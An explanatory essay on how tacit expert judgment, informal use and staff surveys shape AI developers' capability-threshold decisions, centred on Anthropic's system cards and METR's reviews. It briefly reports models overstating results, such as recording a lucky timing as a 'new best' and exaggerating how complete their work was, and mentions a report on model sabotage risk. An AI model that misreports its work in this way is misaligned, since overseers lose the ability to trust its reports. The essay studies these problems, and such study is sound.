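# Tacit expert judgment and informal model assessment in AI safety decisions

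## How hands-on judgment enters decisions about AI models

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide whether the model is safe to release. It relies partly on formal tests, in which staff give the model biology questions, programming jobs or hacking exercises and count how many it gets right. It also relies on researchers who have worked with the model for days or weeks and have formed a view of what it can do. These views are often tacit judgments, which are conclusions that experts reach from experience without being able to state all their reasons. Engineers and doctors make such judgments all the time. In AI they have become more important because the newest models do so well on many tests that the scores are less informative than they used to be.

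### Safety policies, thresholds and system cards

A developer's safety policy states which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that version paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is still voluntary. It is looser than the first in one respect, because Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends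 for the whole industry, and does not bind itself to the recommendations if its competitors ignore them. It does commit to periodic risk reports, in which it makes its case for how much danger its models pose.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that can "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration". To conclude that progress has accelerated this much, the company must "observe or expect" twice the fastest sustained rate from the time before AI contributed much to the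 work, and must find it plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so the effective scale of the models grows ninefold. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold, which is two normal years of growth in one. The policy gives no way to measure "significantly", "expect" or "plausible", and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

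A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. It is usually the first place outsiders can look for the reasoning behind a release. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it repeated the warning on the web page where it logs changes to the policy, and added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still determined that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

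### One model, from testing to release

Suppose a developer has just finished training a model called Heron. The developer's safety policy has a threshold for models that could do the work of the company's researchers, and managers hope to release Heron in six weeks.

The testing team has to begin by choosing which tasks will represent "the work of a researcher", since nobody can test everything. Programming problems are convenient because a computer can check the answers, but if Heron's testers choose only tasks that can be checked this way, they may overrate it as a researcher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the three measures on which AI progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models for those subjects, and automatic checking makes the training easier. Epoch AI cautioned that progress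 may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Developers could try to avoid choosing tasks by measuring something more basic. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set themselves common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have quite different abilities, and somebody would still have to decide which differences matter.

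Smaller choices affect the score too. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways to improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The testers had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they considered stronger. Anthropic then had to judge whether it had seriously underestimated its models as a result. It thought this unlikely, and may well be right.

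Someone then has to interpret Heron's results. Suppose it completes 60% of the research tasks, where the previous model completed 45%. That score does not show whether Heron is now close to replacing a researcher. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Fifteen more points on a test might reflect a small change in ability or a very large one.

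A dispute of this kind arose in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's published findings with the wording of Anthropic's threshold and concluded that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and had not seen the confidential version. That same week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the filing on November 10 to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Much of the disagreement was over how to interpret a definition that everyone could read.

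While the testers argue over the 60%, people around the office have been using Heron every day. Some researchers find it excellent at tracking down bugs and poor at deciding which experiment to run next. One has noticed that it gives up at odd moments. This kind of informal assessment, in which people use a model and note how it behaves, is called a vibe check. It has no fixed questions and produces no score, and two people may form different impressions because they asked for different things. Its advantage is that users find strengths and failures that no test designer thought of. The overall impression may decide the outcome of the release meeting, as staff's experience of Claude Mythos Preview partly did at Anthropic in April 2026. Managers may also set it aside, as OpenAI's did in April 2025 when some testers felt that an update to its GPT-4o model was slightly off.

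### Why judgment weighs more as tests saturate

An evaluation is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. The best-known example is METR's measure of "time horizon". METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to estimate this length, and it begins to run out of them when the model is strong.

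By March 2026, AI models had nearly saturated METR's time-horizon task suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so this more than twelvefold range covers roughly two years of progress. Cotra attributed the wide interval to near-saturation, and added that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed, rather than measured, how long they would take a human. Even before models neared saturation, the measure could miss differences that were plain in use. METR's intervals for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later, overlap substantially, though critics of the measure regard Claude 3.5 Sonnet as obviously stronger.

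The human completion times behind METR's time horizons are another weakness. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, and uses a rough estimate where nobody succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. METR's trend is therefore much more reliable than its estimate for any one model, but a threshold set at a fixed level of ability depends on that estimate.

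METR returned to the problem on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results from public models on abilities relevant to automating AI research, and added in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, describes one new task, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

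A harder test of this sort is no longer saturated, but its score is now an expert's opinion. Tacit judgment used to enter after the test, when someone interpreted the result, and now enters during the marking. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. OpenAI encountered a related difficulty that week, reporting that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. According to Newsroom America, people disagree about what the gap means.

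Other measurements have run into practical trouble. METR used to time software developers at work to see how much AI helped them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes. METR said it was exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of the agents' transcripts. Outside measurements may also arrive too late to help Heron's developer, which has six weeks. METR warns on the page where it posts its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay an estimate until some time after a model's release, and that it may skip some models entirely.

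### Knowing more than one can tell

The modern form of the idea that experts know things they cannot put into words comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British philosopher who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In the standard example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd of thousands but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person has and acts on but cannot fully express. A tacit judgment may draw on such knowledge, but it may also be mistaken, since a wrong hunch can feel just like a right one.

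Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, divided tacit knowledge according to why it is tacit. People could write some of it down but have not. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread machine in 1985, its engineers could not get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. What the engineers needed to know could be written in one sentence, although they took another year to build the movement into a machine.

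Other knowledge is hard to write down. Collins included bodily skills such as riding a bicycle, which scientists might one day explain even though the rider cannot. The hardest to write down is knowledge that belongs to a community, such as a native speaker's sense of what sounds right. People acquire it by living among others who have it, and Collins saw no prospect of turning it into explicit rules.

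Assessing a model probably draws on both knowledge that people simply haven't written down and knowledge that is hard to put into words. As an example of the first, a researcher who says that Heron "falls apart on long jobs" may, when a colleague asks, find five transcripts in which it lost track of its instructions after the third hour. A sense of which research ideas are worth pursuing seems closer to the second, like a native speaker's sense of what sounds right. METR's staff could say which evaluation designs were useful, but they would find it much harder to write a rule that led a stranger to the same verdicts.

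Collins also studied a case that bears on what outsiders can learn from documents. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had measured the quality factor of sapphire crystals, a measure of how slowly their vibrations die away. Western laboratories could not reproduce the results and began to doubt them. They trusted the results again only when Western and Russian scientists made the measurements together.

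### What a record can hold

A record of a tacit judgment can include the conclusion, the expert's stated reasons, and the raw material behind it, such as transcripts, working notes and survey answers. For Heron, the conclusion might be the single line "does not meet the research threshold". An outsider who has only that line can check who signed it and when, and can later compare it with what the model turns out to do, but can't tell whether the verdict had good grounds. With enough such lines, preferably with probabilities attached, an outsider could see how often the company's experts are right.

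When an expert gives reasons for a verdict, an outsider can check whether they fit the wording of the threshold, whether the cited tests exist, and whether the expert has left an obvious objection unanswered. It is much harder to tell whether those reasons led to the verdict, because the expert may have decided first and come up with a respectable argument afterwards. The raw material helps with this, because a reviewer with the transcripts can read the sessions in which Heron failed, look for others in which it succeeded, and form a separate view. But the reviewer sees only what the staff thought to keep and what the company agrees to show.

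METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers its main conclusions, which METR could publish freely, and some of the reasons for them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it might help other developers move faster. The terms of the assessment allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Full access would not have ended the argument, since METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain what to make of it.

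For anyone outside the company, it matters whether hands-on judgment is reliable, that is, whether people who have spent weeks with a model know something about it that the scores leave out. It also matters whether the company can record that judgment for others to check without making it worse. A researcher who knows that an auditor will read the notes may start to write for the auditor, and perhaps to think that way as well. The quality of the records can also differ from the quality of the judgment, since researchers may write down almost nothing about a sound judgment and document a poor one thoroughly.

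## What developers' safety reports disclose about their judgment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, is probably the most detailed public account of a developer relying on its staff's experience with a model. Mythos Preview was so much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. The company still had to decide whether the model had reached the thresholds in its safety policy. It decided that the model had not done so for automated AI research, but wrote that it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

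### Why Anthropic fell back on daily use

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated tasks to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold. A model that failed them presumably lacked abilities that any researcher needs. Mythos Preview did too well for the tasks to be useful. One task is to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. Anthropic published the scores for comparison but did not use them in its decision. That left trends in performance, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

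Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on its staff's experience. Employees had used the model extensively in their daily work, had looked for places where it could automate that work, and had found that it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final call under the safety policy, reached this judgment from conversations with employees and from watching how research was going. Anthropic considers the judgment informed, but wrote that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", because the model performs so well on any task that is defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

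This explanation is reasonable, because a test with clear answers will miss the model's remaining weaknesses if they lie in vague, long-running work. But a company whose officer was wrong could write the same sentence, so the explanation's credibility depends on the supporting evidence.

Anthropic itself also pointed out a gap in the argument. A model might speed up research dramatically through a few narrow abilities without being able to replace anybody. Anthropic thought this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a narrow ability would have to be extreme to make such a difference. It expected that staff would readily notice an ability that extreme, so it was relying partly on staff to notice something they might have overlooked.

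### Failures picked from daily work

Anthropic published three annotated failures to illustrate what the officer had seen. In one, an employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on adapting software to a different kind of chip. The employee caught four factual errors over 38 turns, and a requested "triple-check" turned up more, including a function the model had invented. The model also mistook a training run's target figure for its progress figure and reported that the run had finished.

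In another, a user asked whether Anthropic's API rejects two user messages in a row. The model agreed that it does not, and added a far-fetched explanation for some padding in the code. It then reversed itself, relying on outdated documentation it remembered. When the user asked it to test this, a simple request showed that the API accepts such messages. In the last example, the model had been speeding up a program. It ran about 160 further experiments, most on identical code, and recorded a lucky result of 7.473 microseconds as a "new best", although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

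A programmer can repeat the test of the interface and confirm the answer, but outsiders cannot check how typical these examples are. Anthropic searched internal complaints for cases that were representative and easy to share, using Claude to find and summarise them before people vetted the results. It gave no failure rate and no comparable selection of sessions that went well. Human researchers also misread progress figures and report their best run, so the examples support the verdict only if Mythos Preview makes such mistakes much more often than they do. Anthropic replies that the model makes strange choices no human researcher would make, and that several full-time employees had worked on these problems for months without solving them. If so, a better prompt would probably not have turned the model into a researcher.

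An external partner, which Anthropic did not name, gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to get as far. It also reported that the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff had much the same complaints, so the partner's report gives their assessment some outside support, though readers have to take the problem and the scoring on trust.

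### A rising trend, and whether AI caused it

Anthropic also measured how fast its models were improving. It adapted an index from Epoch AI that uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model's ability can be estimated from whichever benchmark scores are available. Anthropic plotted the index scores of its best models over time, chose a breakpoint, and fitted one straight line before it and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that the pace of improvement doubled after the breakpoint.

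With three different breakpoints, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The threshold in the safety policy concerns a doubling, so most of that range seems to count against Anthropic's conclusion. The range is wide because the evidence is limited. The lines pass through only a few models, few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic acknowledged that other reasonable benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

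Outsiders can apply the method to public scores, but they cannot reproduce Anthropic's figures because they include internal benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump, raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for those benchmarks, which would inflate its scores. It also suggested that the jump might be temporary if it came from an unusually large amount of computing power.

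Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold, so Anthropic had to explain where the gains came from. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the important advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. External reviewers received more information, but the public summary is one paragraph long and doesn't give the number of people interviewed or the questions they answered. The interviewees also had to judge how much credit for their own discoveries belonged to a tool, which is hard to do objectively.

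One of Anthropic's other arguments is easier to examine because readers can follow it without inside information. Any help that AI gave in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the trend cannot show what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This again leaves the question of Mythos Preview's own contribution to the staff's judgment.

The other is that progress rises less than productivity, since researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Employees reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. This estimate depends heavily on the elasticity, or how strongly progress responds to researchers' productivity, which Anthropic did not publish. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity and a 40-fold gain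 doubles the pace, the exponent is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by about 30%. An outsider who thinks the exponent is 0.5 would conclude that a fourfold gain is already enough to double the pace.

In the early weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. In other cases, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit.

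This is some evidence against acceleration, as Anthropic argued, but it is also evidence that people who work with a model every day can misjudge it within weeks. That matters because the determination rests mainly on the judgment of such people. Anthropic acknowledged that it investigated only the impressive claims, so nobody knows how many contributions the staff had underrated. Readers also cannot check the individual cases, because Anthropic described none of them.

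### Impressions as illustration

The same card later has a section called "Impressions", which Anthropic included for the first time. The public normally learns what a model is like by using it. Few people would be able to use Mythos Preview, so Anthropic collected observations from employees in various roles, along with outputs they had found striking or funny.

Some of these observations are about personality. Employees found the model opinionated, less inclined to flatter than its predecessors, and oddly keen to end conversations. Anthropic also let the model read internal discussions about itself and asked it to describe its own habits, then warned readers that the model tends to tell overly neat stories. Other observations are about ability. For the first time, early testers could leave the model to work alone on tasks that took many hours. Its mistakes were subtler than before, and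 several engineers said that their own ability to check its work was now the bottleneck. Staff who keep Anthropic's systems running found that it spotted faults very quickly, but they could not leave it unsupervised in a live system because it often mistook correlation for causation.

Anthropic asked readers to treat the material in "Impressions" as illustration, not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. This is odd, because an engineer's remark that the model confuses correlation with causation is the same kind of observation that settled the research threshold about 160 pages earlier. The officer presumably heard many more such remarks and weighed them against each other, but readers see little of that. They learn more about what employees thought from "Impressions" than from the determination.

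In the section, people who gave the model long jobs and came back later were impressed, while some who worked with it interactively found it slow and got less out of it. An officer who had talked mainly to one of these groups would have formed a different picture of the model. Anthropic did not say how many people were in each group.

### Later calls, some closer than others

The judgments in Anthropic's biology sections are easier to inspect, because the company asked experts for ratings and stated before the result which ratings would worry it. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and scored that help from 0 to 4. If at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, had given a 4, Anthropic would have treated that as a meaningful sign of danger involving novel weapons. No one gave a 4, and the median was 2. The ratings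 are still opinions, but a reader can see how they led to the conclusion.

The wording of the threshold was less stable. In April it referred to models that could "significantly help" capable groups develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, but said that it had not meant this and would probably revise the text. By June, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos 5, a model had to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading human expertise to meet the threshold.

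Even under the new wording, Anthropic described its conclusion that Mythos 5 fell short as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence against that conclusion came from a plant biology exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists beat all three teams with specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But five other teams produced attack plans that all had critical gaps, and reviewers found the model weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from its errors. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 near the threshold and restricted access to its advanced biology abilities despite concluding that it fell short. When the company repeated the exercise with a later model and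 five biologists, the specialists did marginally better, which shows that one result from six teams is weak evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, contains a judgment call about a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets of the campaigns were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score. But the targets would have been just as artificial if the model had scored low, and Anthropic did not say whether it would have called a low score inconclusive too.

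Anthropic's conclusion about automated research hardly changed from one system card to the next. The Claude Opus 5 card, released between those for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, again found that the model was not close to substituting for the company's researchers. For Mythos 5.1, daily use was again "the most significant factor", but this time Anthropic quoted no failures and described them only in general terms, such as the model stating guesses as facts and exaggerating how complete its work was. The company also relied on internal measures of acceleration, many of which it had redacted from its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

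The Mythos 5.1 card did add a threshold that outsiders could hold Anthropic to. It stated that a model able to replace the company's research staff should score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which a model has to diagnose faults that Anthropic's engineers really dealt with. Mythos 5.1 scored below that threshold and slightly below Opus 5. Impressions from use still influenced how Anthropic interpreted the result. Its staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for such work, so Anthropic suggested that the comparison between the two models' scores might be an artifact of the test.

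Anthropic published its newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, on November 9. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writing that these threshold assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes", and added that they lead to good decisions most of the time. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic on biology but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz thought the company was plainly wrong not to treat the automated research threshold as met, since METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

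### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When OpenAI has publicly reported being unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability, it has tended to assume the model does. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would apply the safeguards for a model that could. It took the same approach to hacking ability in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Anthropic similarly treats its recent models as having reached the threshold for known biological weapons, without claiming to be sure. This approach makes undisclosed expert judgment less important, because outsiders don't need to trust an expert's opinion that a model is safe enough without the safeguards. It also discloses less, since readers see OpenAI's test results and the assumption it made, but no account comparable to Anthropic's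 of what employees thought after using the model.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the levels of ability it considers critical, so that a model can trigger a warning before it becomes dangerous. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The card shows more clearly than Anthropic's cards where a test result triggered a rule, but it discloses less about how the company then decided that the model was still below the critical level.

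### What the reports leave out

Anthropic's cards also include findings from outside testers, but these may not make up for what the company leaves out. METR (2026) explained that its assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Such summaries can also be out of date. METR said its observations in the card for Mythos 5.2 dated from September 23, before it had finished a larger investigation that drew on much more internal information.

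In the formal process Anthropic describes, its subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination. The write-ups and comments stay inside the company, so a reader of the card cannot tell whether any colleagues objected, or whether the officer had reached a view before anyone drafted the reasons for it. The card contains what Anthropic chose to write about its decision, which may differ from how it decided.

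## Staff surveys as evidence about a model's capability

When Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer summarizes conversations with colleagues, outsiders cannot tell how many people held each view. A staff survey partly solves this problem, because the company asks employees who have used the model the same questions and publishes how many gave each answer. Anthropic has mainly asked whether the model could do the job of a junior or entry-level researcher, and has also asked how much more productive the model makes its employees.

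### The surveys, model by model

Anthropic surveyed seven members of its technical staff about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes on its strengths and weaknesses, and kept the transcripts. None of the seven thought it could completely automate the work of a junior machine learning researcher. Six estimated their productivity gains, at 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. Four of the seven said that most of the gain came from Claude Code, the program through which they used the model, rather than from any improvement over the previous model. An auditor with access to the notes and transcripts could trace each verdict to the sessions behind it, which would be impossible if the company had kept only a ticked box.

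For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic could rule out the research threshold if a majority of the surveyed staff thought the model could not automate a junior researcher's job and a majority also put their productivity gain below threefold. A thread started by the forum writer wunan gives the heavy users' median gain as twofold and their mean gain as more than threefold. The median satisfied the productivity condition, but the rule was lenient. A model could pass even if a quarter of the people who knew it best thought it could replace a junior colleague, which would be good reason to worry.

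Automated tests could show whether a model was able to fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job only if it scored below certain thresholds. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those thresholds by its release in February 2026, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. Their estimates of the productivity gain from the model ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate such a job, even with the scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) expected in the near future. The same page reports that some respondents thought the model would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding, and an experimental scaffold had more than doubled its performance on one test. The respondents' answers therefore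 depended on how much they expected scaffolding to improve.

The result also became unanimous only after Anthropic followed up with five of the 16, who had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic reported that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) notes that one of them thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Four gave it even odds of becoming one within three months. The count for Opus 4.6 was zero out of 16, but that survey had also produced five worrying answers before the follow-up. Readers can compare the two counts only if Anthropic questioned the Mythos Preview respondents in the same way. Anthropic published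 an extended account of the survey in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz was struck by the "extreme gap" between the answers on whether the model was already a replacement and those on whether it was likely to become one within three months.

### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the model could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. METR examined this argument in a review published in May 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

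The most serious problem in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the survey's lowest answer option was too broad. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so respondents who thought the idea absurd had to choose the same answer as those who put the chance just below 50%.

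If all 16 employees privately put the chance that the model met the threshold at 45%, each would tick the lowest box. Anthropic could then truthfully report that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although its staff thought it almost as likely as not. If 15 of them put the chance at 1% and the last one put it at 60%, Anthropic would have to report one believer, which looks worse, but the average probability would be just under 5%. The survey could not distinguish 1% from 45%, a difference that matters greatly when the danger is a catastrophe.

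METR also objected to the survey's framing. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic would need if the model crossed the threshold. According to a statement in bold at the top, the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the title, the opening statement and the table's label could all push people towards answering "no", though it did not think it improper to mention the survey's purpose.

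The follow-up might have done the same. Anthropic went back only to the employees whose answers implied higher risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had only the company's summaries, and it rated the issue as minor. That rating may be too generous, because checking for mistakes in only one direction would bias the count even if every correction was right. Nobody followed up with the 11 people who ticked "unlikely", some of whom may have had a harder threshold in mind than the real one or might have raised their estimates after more thought.

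One of the five never gave the answer that Anthropic attributed to them. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted them among the participants who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have said that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. It left the issue out of an updated review, published alongside the original, because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", which the survey question had used, to the report's description of the scaffolding improvements.

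Two of METR's objections would apply even to a well-designed survey. The threshold concerns full automation, but a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without it, for example by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing the results while humans chose the direction of the research. Anthropic had also assumed that a model would automate AI research before it automated dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it, since none of the 16 employees had been asked about biology.

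METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had run its own tests on the model, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The staff were apparently right, but that adds little to the survey's credibility, because the published result would have been the same if they had all put the probability close to 50%.

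METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of what access they had to the model and for how long. These changes would take Anthropic very little effort.

### Sixteen opinions about one model

METR rated the small sample as a minor issue. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them nearly one time in five. A larger sample would show more accurately what the staff think, but it would do much less to show whether they are right.

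Colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. The 16 respondents all worked at one company, on similar problems, with the same model and much the same tools. If the scaffolding limited the model's performance, it did so for all of them. They also talk to each other, so a story about the model botching a long job may influence the answers of several people who never saw it happen.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent opinions. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *r*, their average opinion is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 people are worth about three independent opinions, and a hundred people are worth only slightly more than three. Nobody has published the correlation for Anthropic's staff, so 0.3 is just an illustration, but with any substantial correlation, asking more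 colleagues soon adds little.

It would help more to ask people whose mistakes are likely to differ, such as outside researchers with access to the model or staff who used it with different scaffolding. METR especially doubted that respondents who had not spent much time with a model could judge the upper limit of what it might do with better scaffolding. Even experience with the current setup may not help much, because respondents would be judging a setup that nobody has tried yet.

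### Feeling faster and being faster

METR's scepticism about the survey came partly from a randomised trial it had run in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They then recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had made them roughly a fifth faster, so on average they overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The trial used AI tools from February to June 2025, so its result is now dated.

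The slowdown itself is of little use for judging today's models. The misperception is more worrying, because experienced programmers were estimating the time they had just spent on their own work, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. To estimate how productive they would have been without AI, people have to guess about something that did not happen, and better models may not make that guess any easier.

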